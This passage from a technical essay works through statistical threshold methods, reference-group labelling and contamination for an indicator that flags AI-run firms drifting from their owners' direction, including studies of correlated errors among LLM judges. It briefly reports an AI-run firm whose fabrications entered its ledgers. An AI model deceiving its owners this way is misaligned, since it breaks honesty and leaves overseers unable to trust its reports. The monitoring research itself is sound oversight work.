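The ideal threshold is the score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all faithful organizations exceed. A threshold at $T_{(k)}$ breaks the budget if it is below the ideal threshold, which happens when at least $k$ of the $n$ reference scores are below the ideal threshold. Each reference score is below it with probability $1-\alpha$, so the number below it is binomial, and $v(k)$ is the probability that this number is at least $k$.

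Suppose that the overseers designed the report-record gap without looking at their 100 reference organizations, and that $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 5%. A threshold at the 98th-lowest score would have an 11.8% probability of exceeding the false-alarm budget, which is more than $\delta$ allows. At the 99th score the probability is 3.7%, so the rule sets the threshold there, leaving one reference organization above it. The naive rule sets the threshold at the 95th score, which leaves five above it and has a 62% probability of exceeding the budget.

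| Reference organizations | Left above by the naive rule | Chance that the naive rule breaks a 5% budget | Left above by the umbrella algorithm | Average true false-alarm rate with the umbrella algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2 | 43% | 0 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 62% | 1 | 2.0% |
| 200 | 10 | 58% | 4 | 2.5% |
| 500 | 25 | 55% | 16 | 3.4% |

The last column shows the effect of the margin. With 100 reference organizations, the overseers accept a false-alarm rate of 5% but get only 2% on average, so they miss more drift. With the two normal distributions from the simulation, a true false-alarm rate of 5% would give a sensitivity of 64%, and a rate of 2% would give 48%. A larger reference group recovers some of the lost sensitivity without any new information about drift, because the overseers can set the threshold closer to the ideal one.

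With this algorithm, the overseers can take both the threshold and the guarantee from the same scores, which most uses of reference data don't allow. They can do so because $n$, $\alpha$ and $\delta$ determine the threshold's rank before anyone looks at a score. The guarantee no longer holds if they look at the scores and then move the threshold to the 97th because a well-known firm has the 98th.

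With 40 statements per firm, the report-record gap can take only 41 values, so many firms will tie, which the simulation avoided. If the two highest reference scores are equal, no reference organization lies above the threshold. The bound still holds, but the rule is stricter than it needs to be. Checking more statements per firm would separate the tied scores.

### How many reference organizations a budget requires

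The strictest threshold that the algorithm can choose is the highest reference score. It breaks the budget with a probability of at most $(1-\alpha)^n$, so the algorithm works only if this is no more than $\delta$:

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\delta$ at 5%, a 5% budget requires 59 organizations and a 1% budget requires 299, the same numbers as for verifying a fixed threshold with no alarms. A 10% budget requires only 29. Keeping the budget at 5% but accepting a 10% chance of breaking it requires 45. (Tong and colleagues print the last two numbers the wrong way round.)

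Overseers with fewer organizations have to raise $\alpha$ or $\delta$. With 30, for example, the tightest budget they can promise to meet at $\delta = 5\%$ is 9.5%. All of these figures apply only if the organizations are independent, and Tong and colleagues name this assumption as a limitation of the method. If the organizations share a model, overseers need more of them.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the score. An indicator that assigned each firm a random number would also meet the budget, but it would flag drifted firms only as often as faithful ones. Tong and colleagues normally train the score on examples from both classes, and they note that more examples reduce the number of missed cases without affecting the control of false alarms. For drift, the overseers have to supply a sensible score from their own understanding, and the algorithm doesn't show whether they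 succeeded.

### Conformal p-values

A related method gives each watched firm a number instead of a yes or no. If its score is $S$ and the reference scores are $S_1, \dots, S_n$, its conformal p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S\}}{n+1}.$$

A firm that ties with or falls below 7 of the 100 reference organizations has a p-value of 8/101, or 7.9%. The overseers raise an alarm if the p-value is at most $\alpha$. If the firm is faithful and comparable to the reference organizations, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of ranking in the top five is 5/101, just under 5%.

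Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) set out the theory in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The data only have to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. They don't have to be independent. The guarantee holds for any score, but Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in practice, since a poor one makes the results uninformative.

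With 100 reference organizations and a 5% budget, a firm sets off an alarm when at most four reference organizations score as high as it does. The threshold is the 96th score, counting from the lowest, which is lower than the 99th score used by the umbrella algorithm. It can be lower because its guarantee is weaker. The false-alarm rate stays within 5% only on average over the reference groups the overseers might have drawn, and there is a 44% chance that the group they drew gives a true rate above 5%.

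Bates and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds on average across many researchers with different data sets, which may not satisfy a researcher who has paid for one expensive data set and has to rely on it. They also calculate how much the true rate varies between data sets. The spread relative to the target is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so a 1% budget needs ten times as many reference organizations as a 10% budget for the same relative precision. Even with 1,600 reference cases, the true rate can easily exceed 1.5% when the target is 1%.

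A regulator would normally have one reference group and apply the resulting threshold to every watched firm each month. If that group happened to look unusually faithful on the indicator, all the faithful firms would face too many false alarms, and further monitoring with the same threshold wouldn't average out the error. So the umbrella algorithm suits a regulator who has promised to stay within a false-alarm budget. Conformal p-values seem more useful for ranking firms, because an investigator can start with those that have the smallest.

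With $n$ reference organizations, no p-value can be below $1/(n+1)$. For 100 organizations the minimum is 1/101, or 0.99%, and every firm that outscores all of them gets this value, however large the margin. A test with a 0.5% false-alarm budget would therefore never raise an alarm with this group. That budget requires at least 199 reference organizations for the average guarantee and at least 598 for the stronger one.

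### Deriving a budget from the capacity to investigate

So far the 5% has come from nowhere in particular. Statisticians often use it out of habit, but overseers can derive a budget from the number of alarms they are able to investigate. Suppose a regulator checks 200 firms every month and has staff for two investigations a month. If all the firms are faithful, the expected number of false alarms is 200 times the false-alarm rate, so the budget is

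$$\alpha = \frac{2}{200} = 1\% \text{ per firm-month}.$$

If false alarms average two a month and firms set them off independently, about a third of months will have three or more. The regulator could let the extra cases wait, or could lower the budget to about 0.4% per firm-month, which would keep the chance of three or more false alarms in a month below 5%. Firms on the same model may also set off alarms together, which would make the busy months worse. The same staff investigate real drift, so a budget that fills their time with false alarms leaves them no time for real cases.

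The reference group may be too small for the resulting budget. At $\delta = 5\%$, a 1% budget requires 299 organizations and a 0.4% budget requires about 750. The 100 organizations in the running example support a budget of 3% at best, which would allow six false alarms a month among 200 faithful firms.

One solution is to check each firm once a quarter. The same staff can handle six investigations in three months, and six out of 200 is 3% per check, a rate the reference group is large enough to support. But drift may then continue for up to two months longer before a check could detect it. Adding investigators would avoid the delay, and some regulators may find that easier than finding another 199 faithful organizations.

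### Whether a budget is the right way to choose

Decision theorists would object that a budget based on staffing ignores the two things that ought to determine the threshold: how common drift is and how much harm it does when missed. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) compare the alternatives in *Imbalanced classification*. In the cost-sensitive approach, a false alarm costs $C_F$, a missed case costs $C_M$, and the rule with the lowest expected cost raises an alarm when

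$$P(\text{drifted} \mid x) > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If $\pi$ is the base rate, this is the same as requiring a likelihood ratio above $\frac{C_F}{C_M} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$. So the cost-sensitive rule and the Neyman-Pearson rule both use a cutoff on the likelihood ratio and differ only in how they set it. Can and Ozkan therefore call a limit on false alarms technically equivalent to a choice of error costs.

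Because of this equivalence, overseers who set a budget are implicitly judging how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, even if they haven't considered the question. In the example where records contradict 5% of statements at faithful firms and 15% at drifted ones, a 5% budget led to an alarm at five contradictions. If one firm in ten has drifted, that rule is optimal only if a missed case is between about two and six times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm might take up a few days of an auditor's time, while a firm that no longer follows its owners' direction might do far more damage.

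Suppose a missed case is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 10%, the cost-sensitive rule raises an alarm at two contradictions and flags 60% of the faithful firms. At a base rate of 0.1%, it raises an alarm at six and flags 1.4% of them. Changing only the base rate therefore changes the best false-alarm rate by a factor of more than 40.

This sensitivity is also the main argument for budgets. Nobody has measured the base rate of drift or knows the cost of a missed case, so a regulator who followed the cost-sensitive rule could justify almost any threshold by choosing the inputs. Feng and colleagues report that experts usually can't supply error costs even for severe diseases, and that assigning them is sometimes "difficult or immoral". One published workaround sets the error costs in inverse proportion to the sizes of the two classes, but for drift those sizes depend on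 the unknown base rate. A false-alarm budget instead uses the false-alarm rate, which overseers can measure, and a workload they already know.

Overseers can't calculate the best threshold, but that doesn't show that the budget they adopt gives a threshold close to it. Staffing is also partly a decision. If a regulator has two investigators because nobody thought drift was likely, the 1% budget reflects that opinion. It is probably sensible to start from capacity and then work out, for several assumed base rates and likelihood ratios, how much harm the budget implies a missed case does. If the implied harm looks far too low under most assumptions, the regulator has a reason to ask for more staff.

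Bates and colleagues show that overseers can do part of this without knowing the base rate. They apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once, to conformal p-values. The overseers sort the 200 watched firms from smallest p-value to largest, find the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th p-value is at most $i \times 10\%/200$, and flag the first $i$ firms. On average over reference groups, at most 10% of the flagged firms are faithful, counting months with no flagged firms as zero. The threshold loosens when many firms have high scores.

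The procedure needs very small p-values, but with 100 reference organizations, no p-value can be below 0.99%, so it flags either none of the 200 firms or at least 20 of them. To flag a single firm, the overseers would need 1,999 reference organizations. The procedure also limits only the share of false alarms among the flagged firms, not the number of drifted firms it misses.

### Limiting missed cases instead

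Many people would say that missed drift is the worse error and that the budget should limit that one. Tong and colleagues limit the equivalent error in predicting mass killings, using data from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities around the world. Of the 6,365 observations, 60 preceded the onset of a state-led mass killing in the following year. The algorithm limits the error for whichever class its user puts first. They put the onsets first, so their budget limits the chance of failing to predict an atrocity, and they try to keep false alarms low within that limit.

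A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did best of the three methods they compared. The results suggest that political scientists who want a false-alarm rate of at most 40% can limit the share of missed onsets to about 20%, with 90% confidence. This guarantee is weak, partly because there are few onsets. The algorithm trains the score on half of them and holds out the other half to set the threshold. With 30 held-out onsets, even a perfect score couldn't support a limit on misses below 7.4% with 90% confidence.

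Still, 60 known onsets made it possible to limit the more serious error. Overseers have no confirmed cases of drift to hold out, so they have to limit false alarms even if they think missing drift is worse.

Limiting false alarms does not also keep missed cases low. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) applied the umbrella algorithm to COMPAS, a data set on whether criminal defendants reoffend. Across 1,000 random divisions of the data, the error that the algorithm limits was typically below its 25% target, while the other error was well above 25%. When the two groups overlap heavily, even a tester who knew both distributions might be unable to keep both errors within their limits.

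Their solution is to let the test return no decision on unclear cases and to limit both error rates among the cases it decides. This would appeal to overseers, who could send the undecided organizations for a closer audit. But the method sets two thresholds and checks both error rates on labelled examples, which here would have to include both faithful and drifted organizations. Even guaranteeing only that an indicator misses at most 5% of drifted organizations would require scores from at least 59 organizations known to have drifted.

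## What "known to be faithful" means, and what a wrong label does

The calculations so far assume that all 100 reference organizations are faithful. Someone has to judge whether each one is, and that judgment can be wrong. Including a few drifted organizations by mistake usually makes the indicator look worse than it is. Excluding faithful organizations because something about them resembles drift is more dangerous, because it makes the false-alarm rate look lower than it is.

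### Faithful to whom, by what standard and for how long

A usable label specifies the principals, the standard and the period. An example is "From January to December 2025, the firm followed its board's written resolutions and never broke the same resolution in more than two months."

The label should name the principals because they may disagree. If two people each own half of a firm, and one tells it to reinvest the profits while the other tells it to pay them out, the firm cannot be faithful to both, so the label should also specify how the principals give directions, such as by a board vote. Overseers should apply the same rule to the firms they watch, so that a false alarm means the same thing there as in the reference group.

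The period matters because a lasting departure takes time to recognize. If a firm began ignoring an instruction in November, an auditor who visits in December will find a few weeks of lapses that look like ordinary confusion. Labeling a year's records some months after the year ends is safer. The label then applies only to that year's records.

### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose the owners of a bakery chain tell it to open four shops a year. They privately come to regret this but never tell the firm, which keeps opening shops. The chain is still faithful because the instruction still stands. If it had guessed their new wishes and stopped expanding, it would have departed from that instruction, even if the owners were relieved. Once the owners learned that it had stopped and approved, their approval would become the new instruction. An auditor who interviews owners should ask for evidence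 of what they told the firm at the time, because their memories may have shifted to match what they want now.

An organization can also follow the letter of its mandate and defeat the purpose. A city council might direct its housing agency to answer every complaint within two days, and the agency might send instant automatic replies and repair nothing. The agency is faithful to the text of its mandate but has drifted from its evident purpose. Judging by purpose seems closer to the reason for watching for drift, but it leaves more to the auditor's judgement. Overseers can show how much the false-alarm rate depends on that judgement by reporting it with and without the disputed cases. If 3 of 100 organizations set off alarms, and 2 of those 3 are among 6 whose faithfulness is disputed, the rate is 3% with the disputed cases and 1.1% (1 of 94) without them.

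Some organizations have been faithful only because they were never tempted. A firm that runs a car park at fixed prices may go a year without an instruction that is costly or awkward to follow. It still counts as faithful for that year, because the definition concerns what the firm did, not how it might behave under pressure. But faithful firms that face difficult choices probably make more exceptions and corrections, which could widen the gaps between their reports and their records. A false-alarm rate measured on untempted firms may therefore be too low for firms that face such choices.

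Ordinary slack is the most common difficulty in labeling an organization faithful. Employees at well-run firms pad their mileage claims and file reports late, and the owners mostly know and put up with it. A standard that allowed no slack would leave the reference group almost empty, or full of unusually strict organizations. A very loose standard would admit firms whose managers run them for their own benefit. A reasonable tolerance is whatever slack the principals accept when they know about it, and the overseers should set it before they see any scores.

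### Grounds for calling an organization faithful

Overseers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they have to infer it from how an organization was built, from an audit, from the date of its records, or from the absence of any detected fault.

Some organizations could hardly have acted unfaithfully, because controls prevented it. Suppose an AI system prepares a charity's grants, but the bank releases a payment only after two trustees have signed for it. The system can't send money on its own, but it could still describe applicants misleadingly, and busy trustees might sign for grants they would never have chosen. Controls that covered everything would leave the system so few decisions that the charity would barely count as AI-run.

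An independent audit can cover much more of an organization's conduct, but its value depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment on environmental audits of industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the existing system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the permitted standard when true emissions were typically higher. A reference group of plants with clean audits would therefore have included many violators. When the researchers changed the auditors' incentives, the auditors reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that broke the standard. Overseers who rely on audits should choose and pay the auditors themselves.

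The audit also has to examine faithfulness itself. A clean financial audit is evidence that a firm's accounts are fair, but a firm can keep fair accounts while pursuing a goal that its owners rejected.

Records from before an organization used any AI rule out drift caused by AI systems, but not drift caused by human managers who ignored the owners. Overseers could narrow the label to "not drifted because of AI", but they would then have to count an alarm at a firm with an embezzling manager as false, even though the indicator had detected real drift. Without an audit or other support, an early date is therefore weak evidence that an organization was faithful.

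### How much corporate fraud goes undetected

The easiest basis for calling an organization faithful is that nobody has found anything wrong with it. A regulator could assemble a reference group in an afternoon by listing firms with no sanctions or lawsuits. The value of such a list depends on how much misconduct stays hidden. Researchers can estimate this for corporate fraud by using the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen.

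Andersen audited Enron, the energy company that fell apart in an accounting scandal in late 2001. Andersen's other clients soon had to find new auditors, while journalists and short sellers searched among them for the next Enron. Before the scandal, these clients had shown no more signs of fraud than other companies. If the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud among them, the share of fraud that normally comes to light is

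$$P(\text{caught} \mid \text{fraud}) = \frac{\text{share of other companies caught}}{\text{share of former Andersen clients caught}}.$$

The comparison covers 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large US companies. It counts misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and was revealed by the end of 2003. The ratio was 0.29 for securities fraud detected by auditors, 0.34 for restated accounts (excluding clerical errors), 0.47 for securities-fraud lawsuits by shareholders, and 0.52 for enforcement actions by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). New auditors were best placed to find the first two kinds of misconduct. Pooling those two gives a ratio of 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.45, so about two frauds in three go undetected.

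In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives a total of about 10%. So among the companies with no detected fraud, the share committing it anyway was roughly

$$\frac{10\% - 3.4\%}{100\% - 3.4\%} \approx 7\%.$$

A clean history is much weaker evidence of faithfulness under a stricter standard. If a faithful company's accounts can contain nothing worse than clerical errors, then 13.5% of companies have a detected violation and an estimated 41% have a violation, detected or not. About 32% of the companies with no detected violation would therefore have hidden misreporting.

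These figures could be off in either direction. The scrutiny of Andersen's clients probably missed some fraud, in which case the share that normally stays hidden is higher than estimated. But nervous new auditors may have demanded restatements that other auditors would not have, which would make the estimate too high. Companies usually settle shareholder lawsuits before a verdict, so the 10% is based on allegations, not proven fraud. Fraud and drift also overlap only partly, although a company that misleads its shareholders has usually stopped doing what they direct.

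For AI-run firms, a clean history is probably even weaker evidence of faithfulness. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection relied on employees, the media and industry regulators rather than on investors, the SEC and auditors. People with access to information were significantly more likely to blow the whistle. A firm run by AI agents has few employees with such access, so its misconduct could stay hidden for longer.

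### Labels that depend on the indicator

The label can have any basis except the indicator being tested. Suppose the overseers drop every organization with a report-record gap above 10%, because a wide gap looks suspicious, and then count how many of the rest have a gap above 10%. They will count zero, whatever the true false-alarm rate is.

Medical researchers call this incorporation bias, which arises when the test under study is part of the standard used to judge it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that it leads to overestimates of both sensitivity and specificity. The mistake is easy to make. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* examines three studies of how well police evaluators recognize drug impairment. All three included the field sobriety test among the tests under study and also used it to decide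 who was impaired.

Hiding the score from the auditor prevents this, but it doesn't help if the auditor and the indicator use the same evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the researchers compared the AI system with a human reading of the same image or left the source of the label unclear. If a lesion doesn't appear in the image, the human reader and the AI system will both miss it. One commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3% against readers of the same images, but only 47.9% against specialists who read three-dimensional scans without seeing the AI's results.

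An auditor who works only from a firm's own ledgers misses the same drift that the report-record gap misses. If the firm's fabrications have entered the ledgers, as happened at HurumoAI, the auditor passes a drifted firm, and the firm also scores low on the report-record gap.

The opposite mistake, failing a faithful firm, distorts the false-alarm rate much more. Suppose that 5 of 100 faithful firms have gaps above 10% because their clerks correct the ledgers after the reports have gone out. An auditor who reads the same ledgers may take the contradictions for deception and fail four of these five firms, even without seeing any scores. Only one of the remaining 96 firms sets off an alarm, so the measured rate is 1.0% when the true rate is 5%.

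The auditor does better to use evidence that the indicator doesn't draw on, such as statements obtained directly from the bank, suppliers' copies of invoices, a stock count or an interview with the owners. This evidence may be less complete than the ledgers, so the auditor may make more mistakes. But failing some faithful firms for reasons unrelated to their scores only shrinks the reference group and doesn't bias the measured rate.

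### Audits by AI systems

Overseers might want AI systems to do the audits, since reading a year of records is expensive, and might expect several models from different companies to catch one another's mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this on large language models (LLMs) that judge which of two responses is better. They compared the models' verdicts with trusted labels and measured how often different models were wrong on the same items.

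The main panel had ten judges, made up of five small open-weight models with two prompt styles each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. By the same design-effect formula that applies to organizations on a shared model, the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on 91% to 93% of one set of items. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

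*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. Using a different type of system may do little to avoid shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that the LLMs it tested repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, another kind of automated judge.

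None of these experiments involved audits of firms, where an auditor can request more documents, so the correlations may be different there. But the results make it risky to assume that a second model is an independent check. If the indicator uses an LLM to compare reports with records, an auditor that runs on a rival LLM might misread the same bookkeeping conventions. Hossain and colleagues found a partial remedy in combining frontier and open-weight models, which shared few errors with each other. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Giving the auditor different evidence seems more dependable than changing the model.

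### How drifted organizations change the measured rate

Suppose some drifted organizations get into the reference group anyway. Let $e$ be their share of the group, $f$ the true false-alarm rate and $s$ the probability that one of these drifted organizations sets off an alarm. At a fixed threshold, the measured rate is on average

$$(1-e)f + es.$$

If $e$ is 5%, $f$ is 2% and $s$ is 60%, this comes to $1.9\% + 3.0\% = 4.9\%$. The overseers would think the indicator's false-alarm rate was more than twice as high as it is. At $e = 7\%$, the share of hidden fraud estimated above, they would measure 6.1%. A larger reference group would reduce the random variation in the estimate but wouldn't correct this error.

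Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015) give a medical example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*. Blood culture is the usual standard for judging new typhoid tests, but it misses about half of all infections. If 20 of 100 patients have typhoid, blood culture finds 10 and labels the other 90 healthy, so one in nine of the patients labeled healthy is infected. A new test with a true specificity of 90% and a sensitivity of 80% would appear to have a specificity of 82.2%.

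That calculation assumes that the new test and blood culture make mistakes independently. Storey and colleagues think this is unlikely, since the two tests may rely on related biomarkers. Suppose the new test catches all 10 infections that blood culture finds. With a sensitivity of 80%, it catches 16 of the 20 infections, so it catches only 6 of the 10 that blood culture missed, and its apparent specificity is 84.4%. For the same reason, $s$ in the formula may differ from the indicator's overall sensitivity. It applies only to drifted organizations that were mislabeled as faithful, and those may also be unusually hard for the indicator to detect.

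Contamination can make a good indicator look bad, but the formula limits how much it can lower the measured false-alarm rate. Even if no drifted organization ever sets off an alarm, the measured rate is still $(1-e)f$, so the true rate $f$ is at most the measured rate divided by $1-e$. With 5% contamination, a measured rate of 4.9% means the true rate is at most 5.2%, apart from sampling error.

Solving the formula for $f$ gives a correction:

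$$f = \frac{\text{measured rate} - es}{1-e}.$$

Medical statisticians have similar methods, but according to *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, these methods require the reference standard's error rates to be known and its errors to be independent of the test's. Overseers know neither $e$ nor $s$. If they measure a false-alarm rate of 4.9% and assume that $e$ is 5%, the corrected rate is 0.4% when $s$ is 90%, 2% when $s$ is 60% and 4.1% when $s$ is 20%. It makes more sense to publish that range than a single corrected rate based on one assumed value of $s$.

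### Setting the threshold on a contaminated group

Contamination has a different effect when the overseers use the reference group to choose the threshold. The drifted members tend to have high scores, so they push the threshold up. The true false-alarm rate then falls below the budget, and the indicator misses more drift.

Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, give an example with the same two normal distributions as Tong and colleagues' simulation, which here represent faithful organizations (mean 0) and drifted ones (mean 2). In a clean reference group, a threshold of 1.645 leaves 5% of the scores above it. If 15% of the group has drifted, the threshold $t$ that leaves 5% above it solves

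$$0.85\,[1-\Phi(t)] + 0.15\,[1-\Phi(t-2)] = 0.05,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The solution is 2.52.

| | Clean reference group | 15% drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.645 | 2.52 |
| True false-alarm rate | 5% | 0.6% |
| Sensitivity | 64% | 30% |

The overseers stay well below their false-alarm limit, but they unknowingly lose more than half of their detections. Yao and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations that applied the umbrella algorithm to samples of 200 to 2,000 observations. The true error rate was far below its 5% limit at every sample size.

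They also propose a correction, which needs a second sample with a larger share of the other class. The only such sample the overseers might have is the watched firms. Suppose that 5% of the reference group and 10% of the watched firms have drifted, with $f$ at 2% and $s$ at 60% in both groups. Then 4.9% of the reference group and 7.8% of the watched firms set off alarms, and the correction for the reference group is

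$$\frac{0.05}{0.10 - 0.05} \times (7.8\% - 4.9\%) = 2.9 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Subtracting it from 4.9% gives exactly the true 2%. But the calculation uses the drifted share of each group, which nobody knows. Yao and colleagues ask experts for figures that deliberately understate the contamination, because even unbiased estimates don't control the error rate with high probability. Suppose the overseers can defend only the claim that at least 3% of the reference group has drifted, and they cautiously assume that all the watched firms have. The correction then shrinks to $0.03/0.97 \times 2.9$, or about 0.1 percentage points, which is hardly worth making.

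### When drifted organizations score low

The error reverses if drifted organizations score lower than faithful ones. Their scores then push the threshold down, and faithful organizations set off more alarms than the budget allows. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, derive the condition for conformal p-values. With $n_0$ faithful and $n_1$ drifted organizations in the reference group, the false-alarm rate is at most

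$$\alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1-\alpha-G),$$

where $G$ is the expected share of the drifted members with scores no higher than the threshold. If $G$ is below $1-\alpha$, the drifted members exceed the threshold more often than the budget $\alpha$, and contamination makes the test more cautious. If $G$ is above $1-\alpha$, the guarantee weakens.

The worst case is fairly mild. Suppose 15 of the 100 reference organizations have drifted and all 15 score below the threshold. With a 5% budget, the limit rises only to 5.9%. The extra 0.9 points would matter far less to overseers than the fact that their indicator is nearly useless for detecting that kind of drift.

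### Cleaning the reference group

Drifted organizations with high scores cause most of the error, so overseers may want to delete the highest scorers. Bashari and colleagues tested this kind of deletion on six collections of images. The normal cases were photographs from a standard set, and the outliers came from other sets, such as handwritten digits and house numbers. The target false-alarm rate was 1%. The table shows the actual rates, averaged over the six collections and 100 random splits of the data.

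| Outliers in the reference data | Data left as they were | Highest scorers deleted | 50 highest scorers checked, true outliers removed | All outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

Deletion failed even though the researchers deleted exactly as many cases as there were outliers. Some of the high-scoring cases they deleted were normal, and without them the remaining normal cases looked more uniform than they were. With 5% contamination, the false-alarm rate was more than three times the target.

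Checking the 50 highest scorers and removing only the true outliers worked much better. With 5% contamination, the test then detected 1.8 times as many outliers as it did with the untouched data, compared with twice as many with a perfectly clean set. Using the same 50 checks on a random sample and keeping only the normal cases left at most 50 reference cases. The smallest possible p-value was then about 2%, so the test never raised an alarm at this target.

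The supporting theorem requires the number of checks to be at most $\alpha(n+1)$. With 100 reference organizations and a 5% budget, that allows only five checks, and the guaranteed bound on the error rate can exceed the budget by about one percentage point. In one experiment, the error rate stayed within its target even with more checks than the theorem allows.

The checks in these experiments were always correct because the researchers knew where every image came from, but an auditor of organizations can't be sure that a check is correct. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that a positive test result may lead readers to search harder for disease, and an auditor who knows that a firm scored high might likewise search harder for drift. Overseers can reduce this problem by including some low-scoring firms in the batch and withholding all the scores from the auditor.

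The same method works when the threshold is fixed in advance. Suppose 5 of the 100 reference organizations set off alarms, and a thorough audit with outside evidence confirms that 3 of the 5 have drifted. Removing those 3 leaves 2 alarms among 97 organizations, or 2.1%. If the auditor can't decide about the other 2, they should stay in the group, because removing them would reduce the measured rate to zero without any evidence that their alarms were correct.

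## Human-run organizations and tightly controlled AI deployments as reference groups

The running example assumes that overseers have 100 faithful organizations to score. Few AI-run organizations have existed long enough for a full-year audit, so overseers will probably have to use substitutes. One option is ordinary human-run organizations, which are plentiful and keep long archives. Another is the set of AI deployments controlled so tightly that their agents could hardly have drifted. Each group differs from the watched firms in its own way, so a false-alarm rate measured on one doesn't mean the same thing as a rate measured on the other.

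| | Human-run organizations | Tightly controlled AI deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the watched firms | Size, sector, ordinary business events, owners who rely on reports | AI models, message volume, speed, complete logs, uniform wording |
| Different from the watched firms | Who makes the decisions and writes the records | How much freedom the agents have and how closely people supervise them |
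| Question the false-alarm rate answers | How often does the indicator fire on ordinary organizational life? | How often does it fire on the work of AI agents that had little chance to drift? |

### Archives from before AI

For the human-run group, overseers can compute the report-record gap from archived records. The archive should end before anyone at the organization used AI for its work, which may be well before the organization officially adopted it. Employees began using chatbots on their own soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Records from 2020 and 2021 avoid that problem but reflect a lot of pandemic disruption, so 2018 or 2019 may be a better choice. An auditor still has to establish that the organization was faithful in that year, because an early date is weak evidence of faithfulness.

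Overseers then match each watched firm with a human-run firm of similar size in the same sector. Revenue or the number of transactions measures size better than headcount, since an AI-run shop with two employees may sell as much as a human-run shop with six. The human-run firm must also have owners who depend on reports. In many small shops the owner works behind the counter and nobody writes reports, so a shop with a hired manager and absent owners is a closer match for Andon Market.

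Human managers also write less, and a year of their reports may contain only 20 statements that an auditor can check. The smaller sample changes the false-alarm rate even if the managers are just as accurate. If records contradict 5% of a firm's statements in the long run, the contradicted share will exceed the 10% threshold in 4.8% of samples of 40 statements and 7.5% of samples of 20. The auditor should draw the same number of statements from every firm, even if that means using two years of archives for some of them.

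The person who checks the statements shouldn't know which firms are human-run or which the overseers consider faithful. A checker who expects AI agents to invent things might treat an ambiguous invoice as a contradiction at an AI-run firm and as a harmless slip at a human-run one. To prevent this, an assistant can mix the records of reference and watched firms, remove names and mentions of AI, and shift all of a firm's dates by the same amount. The assistant can also rewrite each sampled statement as a plain claim, such as "the supplier received payment by the due date", because the original's style might reveal its author.

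To test whether the blinding worked, overseers can have the checker guess which firms were human-run. With 50 firms of each kind, random guessing gives between 40 and 60 correct answers about 96% of the time. If the checker gets 75 right, the records contained clues about which firms were human-run.

### Human agencies also depart from direction

Political scientists use the term bureaucratic drift for a public agency's departure from the policy legislators enacted. In articles from 1987 and 1989, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained why legislators may be unable to reverse this drift even after they notice it.

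Suppose a pollution rule can be anywhere from 0 (very lax) to 10 (very strict). The House prefers 3, the Senate 5 and the president 7, and they agree on a law at 5. The agency's officials prefer 9. If they enforce the rule at 7, the House and Senate would like to restore it to 5, but the president prefers 7 and would veto the attempt. Leaving aside veto overrides, the agency can keep the policy at 7 indefinitely. If it enforced the rule at 9, the House, Senate and president would all prefer a law at 7, and they could agree to overrule the agency.

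The law still directs the agency in this example to enforce the rule at 5, so the agency has drifted. A study therefore can't treat every agency without AI as faithful.

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that legislators try to prevent such departures in advance through administrative procedures. An agency may have to announce its plans, hear from the people affected and justify its decisions in writing. These requirements slow the agency down and give interested groups time to complain to legislators. They also produce unusually good records. Overseers who choose public agencies for their records may therefore end up with a reference group of the agencies that legislators constrained most heavily, whose reports received more outside scrutiny than an ordinary firm's.

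### A fraud screen tested on human-run companies

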